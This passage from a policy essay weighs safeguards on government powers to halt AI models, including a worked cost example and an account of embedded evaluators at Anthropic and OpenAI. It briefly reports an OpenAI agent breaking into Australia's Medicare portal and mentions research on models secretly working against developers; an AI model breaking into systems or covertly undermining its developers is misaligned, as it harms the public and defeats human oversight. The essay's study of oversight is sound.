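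The Energy Department publishes its orders on its website, but publicity alone did not restrain it. Section 11 requires more of ministers, who must accept responsibility for the policy and publish the bank's objections alongside their own case.

The political risk of using a power probably matters more than publicity does. If a chancellor overruled the Bank of England, investors might sell the pound within minutes, and borrowers would know whom to blame. The cost of keeping Campbell open is much harder to notice. If ten million households shared $600,000 a day, for example, each would pay 6 cents a day.

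Custom also restrained ministers, but it can end suddenly. The Energy Department took over section 202(c) in 1977 and for almost half a century used it only on request, until one decision to act without a request ended that practice. So the long disuse of section 19 is a poor guide to what a determined government would do with it.

### How much the comparison can prove

These are five powers in three countries, and the two that officials expanded are both American. British and Australian ministers can usually get new laws through at least the lower house, so they may have less need to stretch old ones. This could explain much of the pattern even if legislators had drafted all five powers the same way. Two of the unused powers concern central banks, and high inflation had already taught politicians not to interfere with those. One administration is responsible for nearly all the expansion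 of section 202(c).

An unused power can also have effects that no official record shows. A governor who knows that ministers could overrule the Bank may take their views more seriously.

The cases therefore cannot establish which feature restrains ministers, but they can disprove two general claims, since each needs only one clear exception. Section 202(c) shows that an emergency label does not by itself keep a power narrow. Section 11 shows that a government can hold a standing power for more than 60 years, with almost no legal condition on its use, and never use it.

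### What this means for powers over AI

Supporters of emergency powers over AI expect officials to go years without using them. Section 202(c) also went unused for long periods, until an administration found a purpose for it that earlier ones had not considered. A law that let the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency could be put to new uses in the same way if the secretary alone decided what counted as an emergency and when it was over. The secretary might first halt a model that helps hackers, and later treat competition with China, or a developer's refusal to supply the military, as an emergency too.

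The political damage from misusing such a power is hard to predict. Like the Campbell orders, an order against one developer would do the government itself very little harm, and rival developers might welcome it. But millions of people could notice within hours that a popular model had disappeared, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Officials would probably find it easier to misuse the power before a release, when the public does not yet rely on the model and may not know it exists.

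## Which safeguards limit capture and misuse

A captured regulator lets dangerous models through, and a politician who misuses their power blocks safe ones. Most safeguards reduce only one of these errors, and some increase the other. A simple calculation shows how much each error matters when choosing between a standing and an emergency regime.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose one release in 100 is dangerous. Suppose also that a standing regime stops 70 per cent of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones, while an emergency regime stops 30 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent. Let H be the harm from a dangerous release and C the harm from wrongly blocking a safe one.

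In an illustrative set of 20,000 releases, 200 are dangerous and 19,800 are safe. The standing regime stops 140 dangerous models and wrongly blocks 990 safe ones. The emergency regime stops 60 and wrongly blocks 99. The standing regime prevents 80 more dangerous releases but wrongly blocks 891 more safe ones. It is better if 80 × H is greater than 891 × C, or if H is more than about 11 times C.

| State of the standing regime | Extra dangerous models stopped | Extra safe models blocked | Better than the emergency regime if H exceeds |
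|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed (70% and 5%) | 140 − 60 = 80 | 990 − 99 = 891 | 891 ÷ 80, or about 11 times C |
| Captured (35% and 5%) | 70 − 60 = 10 | 990 − 99 = 891 | 891 ÷ 10, or about 89 times C |
| Politically misused (70% and 10%) | 140 − 60 = 80 | 1,980 − 99 = 1,881 | 1,881 ÷ 80, or about 24 times C |
| Captured and misused (35% and 10%) | 70 − 60 = 10 | 1,980 − 99 = 1,881 | 1,881 ÷ 10, or about 188 times C |

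If a wrongful block costs $100 million, a dangerous release would have to do more than $1.1 billion of harm to justify the standing regime as designed, and more than $8.9 billion to justify it after capture. If capture cut the share of dangerous models that the standing regime stops from 70 per cent to below 30, it would never be better than the emergency regime, because it would stop fewer dangerous models and still block more safe ones.

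Capture does more damage than misuse here because it removes most of the standing regime's advantage in stopping dangerous models. This result depends on the emergency regime stopping 30 per cent of those models. If it stopped only 10 per cent, the same degree of capture would raise the ratio from about 7 to about 18.

The result in this example also depends on how common dangerous releases are. If one release in 1,000 were dangerous, H would have to exceed about 112 times C even without capture or misuse. A captured regulator would probably block fewer safe models too. If it wrongly blocked 2.5 per cent of them instead of 5 per cent, the required ratio of H to C after capture would be about 40 instead of 89.

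The table assumes that nobody misuses the emergency regime, but the Energy Department's orders for old power plants show that officials can. If the emergency regime's wrongful blocks also rose to 5 per cent, the standing regime as designed would be better however small H was. The example also leaves out that developers who expect inspection may build safer models, and that an order against a company that criticised the president harms people beyond its customers. It treats all dangerous releases as equally harmful, although one that helped someone start a pandemic could outweigh every wrongful block.

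### Published criteria and reasons

Published criteria mainly reduce wrongful blocks, because a company or a court can compare an order with the standard. In *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy think tank, proposes requiring the Commerce Department to say which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a fault must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put these criteria into law. Some details of the tests could stay classified, but the Atlantic Council objects to the secret threshold in the June executive order because companies cannot plan around a standard that is hidden from them.

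The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more worried about favouritism. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical examples of what the administration could do under secret rules. It could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model and approve a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Publishing the names of early users and the reasons for each delay would make such favouritism much harder to hide.

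Publicity may not stop a determined official, since the Energy Department publishes its power-plant orders and has kept issuing them, but it gives courts something to enforce. Published reasons could also protect the 70 per cent figure if they covered decisions not to act. Requiring the regulator to explain each failed test that led to no order would make a captured regulator's inaction visible. However, developers can train their models to pass published tests, and a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers.

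### Court review

Courts can prevent wrongful blocks or shorten them. If a judge ended each one after 3 days instead of 30, and the cost of a block were proportional to its length, C would fall by nine-tenths under both regimes. In the example, the standing regime as designed would then be better once H exceeded about 1.1 times the cost of a 30-day block, instead of 11 times. Real losses might fall by less, because some customers leave on the first day and do not return.

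Court review has been slow in practice. It took six months in Anthropic's California case and more than a year in the Campbell power-plant case. Congress can require faster review, as it did with the 24-hour deadline for failing financial firms, at least if the judge has a narrow question to answer.

The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any order restricting a model, whatever legal authority officials use. Such review would matter most for export-control orders, which are hard to challenge today.

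Courts do little to limit capture. A company that officials have treated leniently has no reason to sue, and the public may never learn that there was a decision to challenge. Requiring a judge to approve an order before it takes effect, as in Anthropic's October draft bill, may also reduce the share of dangerous models that the government stops.

### Approval by legislators and expiry dates

Requiring legislators' approval reduces wrongful blocks if some of the legislators do not answer to the official who issued the order. British ministers would need approval from the House of Lords as well as the Commons to extend a direction to the Bank of England. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override an order against a model. But the president could veto the override, so it would rarely succeed against the administration that issued the order. Congress would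 have more control if every order lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it. But a divided Congress could then let a necessary order lapse by doing nothing.

The Atlantic Council proposes a milder check. Before suspending public access to a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The commerce and intelligence committees of both houses would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Telling the committees would not delay an order, and it would let members of the opposing party question the evidence.

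Two of these phrases would cause problems. Read literally, "ongoing" harm must have already begun, which makes the test even stricter than one of imminence. Commerce would probably have failed it in June even if the weakness in Fable was serious. The requirement for new evidence is also too strict, because a danger that hasn't changed may not produce any. A law could instead require proof that the danger still exists, judged by someone other than the issuing official.

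An expiry date reduces C by limiting how long a mistake lasts. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, but Anthropic might have conceded less if it had known the order would soon lapse. According to the Atlantic Council, the company's concessions included a promise to coordinate with the government on future models.

### Inspectors' independence from the companies

Rotating inspectors between developers could reduce the risk of cultural capture, since no inspector would spend years with the same staff. The evidence is indirect. Federal and state examiners who took turns at the same American banks gave them different ratings, so a new team may object to faults that the last one tolerated. But those examiners worked for different agencies, and inspectors from a single agency might share its habits. Rotation also loses knowledge. A newcomer could need months to understand a developer's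 systems, and the developer might release several models in that time. Replacing one member of a team at a time would preserve more of that knowledge.

Limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government are meant to stop them from doing favours for a future employer. Many officials evidently care about these limits, since Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal staff kept their own pay below the level at which a limit would apply. A limit for AI inspectors should therefore apply at every pay level. But it would make recruitment harder, since a ban on working for any frontier developer would shut an expert out of most of the field. The government could reduce this problem by paying former inspectors until the ban ends.

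Independent funding could make a regulator both more competent and harder to capture. With enough money, it can employ people who understand the models and so stop a larger share of the dangerous ones. If politicians cannot cut its budget at will, they have less power to pressure it into blocking a critic's model. Congress could charge every frontier developer a levy under a fixed formula and pay the proceeds directly to the regulator. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. Split among seven developers, that averages $12 million each, a small fraction of what they spend on computing power. But Congress would give up one way to discipline a bad regulator, and the regulator's income would fall if the industry shrank.

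### A second body able to act

A second regulator can act when the first does not. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American authorities did. Similarly, the European Commission could restrict an AI model even if an American regulator had been lenient with its developer.

Giving two bodies the power to block models would stop more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. Suppose that capture has left each body able to stop only 35 per cent of dangerous models, and that their errors are unrelated. About 42 per cent of dangerous models would get past both (0.65 × 0.65), so together they would stop about 58 per cent. But if each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe models, together they would block nearly 10 per cent. In the example, the ratio falls from about 89 to about 33. The real improvement would be smaller, because two bodies that relied on the same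 developer for information would often make the same mistakes.

The opposite design requires both bodies to agree. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to carry out safety reviews and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, to restrict a model only on a written finding by CAISI. A politician would have to win over both agencies to punish a company, but a developer could prevent an order by capturing either one. If each body alone stopped 35 per cent, requiring both to agree would stop only about 12 per cent.

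Both agencies also belong to the Commerce Department, so a determined secretary could pressure both. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, or allow another body to act if CAISI ignored strong evidence. The Atlantic Council adds that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI if those results can lead to an order. It concludes that review thresholds should not depend on information that companies volunteer.

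### Fixed prohibitions

A legislature could also leave officials very little to decide. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

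A flat ban is less useful to a company that wants favours, because no official can lawfully approve what the statute forbids, and to a president who wants to punish one developer, because it applies to all of them. If the ban works, it can raise the share of dangerous models stopped to well above 70 per cent.

In the example, a complete pause would stop all 200 dangerous models and all 19,800 safe ones. Compared with the emergency regime, it would prevent 140 more dangerous releases and block 19,701 more safe ones, so it would be the better choice only if H exceeded about 141 times C. Supporters of a ban can reply that losing control of a superintelligent system would be far worse than losing 141 products. The case for the ban therefore depends mostly on how likely such a disaster is, and much less on how well regulators behave.

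The bill would still leave some discretion. Someone would have to decide whether a model had a precursor trait, and a company that disagreed would have a strong reason to lobby whoever wrote the test. The headline of Reason's article suggests the opposite danger, that the listed traits already cover ordinary products. If they do, an administration could choose which of many offenders to prosecute, a long-standing way of misusing strict laws. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would cover far fewer products. Inspectors would still have to judge how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing.

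### METR's access to Anthropic

Independent evaluators cannot block a model, but their evidence should help a regulator stop more dangerous models and fewer safe ones. In October 2026 Anthropic began the closest thing so far to resident inspection of a frontier developer. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

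Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides for itself whether a passage fits them.

Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, but METR depends on Anthropic for its access, which examiners have by law. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues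 that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

### What METR's reviews show about independence

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reporting despite those ties. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were harsher on October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

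Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but weaker evidence that a veto does no harm, because Anthropic was then presenting itself as a leader in outside scrutiny and would have been badly hurt by suppressing a review. A company under more pressure might act differently, and the public might never hear of a review it vetoed.

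The October review used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Two more reviews, based on much deeper access, followed on November 5, and this time Anthropic made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence.

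One of those conclusions contradicts the impression Anthropic had given. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

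METR therefore told the public something important that Anthropic's public report had played down, but it could not make the company act on it. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious obstacle to writing safety standards. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, so researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop one.

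Outside access also creates another target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices on its machines, but they then depend more on the company they are judging.

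### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce investigates how models behave, and Goodfire examines their inner workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it does not have employee-level access.

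| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within fixed categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
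| Other limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what its employees said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. That removes the most obvious reason for leniency, but a nonprofit could still be lenient because it wants to be invited back, and OpenAI intends to offer Transluce a larger assessment in early 2027. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to keep out a difficult critic.

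Goodfire is less of an outside check because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running internally, so Transluce could tell the public nothing about a model of that kind. OpenAI's board will get the full findings through its Safety and Security Committee. A law could require that the same unredacted report go to the regulator, which could act on it.

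Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. It places little burden on OpenAI and lets readers discount a reassuring report based on limited access. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions, and under these agreements the companies still choose how much influence to give them.

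Congress could make the arrangement a real safeguard by giving evaluators a legal right of access, paying them from the levy and letting the regulator settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by December 15 for government support of embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

### Safeguards that conflict with one another

Reviewing an order before it takes effect protects safe models from mistaken restrictions, but it leaves dangerous ones in use while the judge reads the evidence. Review afterwards allows officials to act against a dangerous model sooner, but a safe model may be restricted until the judge rules. A legislature can reduce this conflict by requiring more review for more severe orders. Officials could immediately require closer logging or limit a model to fewer users, and a judge could rule within days on whether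 to continue the order. A complete shutdown would need approval first, unless officials could show that a narrower order would not work. This arrangement would still fail against an attack that took hours, because officials would have to recognise the attack before they could use the exception.

Publishing the reasons for an order conflicts with secrecy in much the same way. If officials had explained why Fable's safeguards were inadequate, attackers could have learned how to defeat them. Officials could publish the order's terms and the criterion the model failed, but show the technical evidence only to the judge, the company and the congressional committees. They could release the evidence once the developer has fixed the weakness. An administration might exaggerate the need for secrecy, so the judge should decide what stays sealed.

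Strict safeguards on orders may also encourage officials to make informal requests instead. After its June request to OpenAI, the administration did not approve a broad launch of GPT-5.6 until about July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The delay lasted about as long as many formal orders might, but it involved no written finding, no deadline and nothing that OpenAI could appeal. Congress could require officials to record each request to delay or restrict a model and report it to the committees within 48 hours, as they would an order. Companies might dislike the publicity, but without such a rule, even a careful statute would cover only the interventions that officials chose to make formal.
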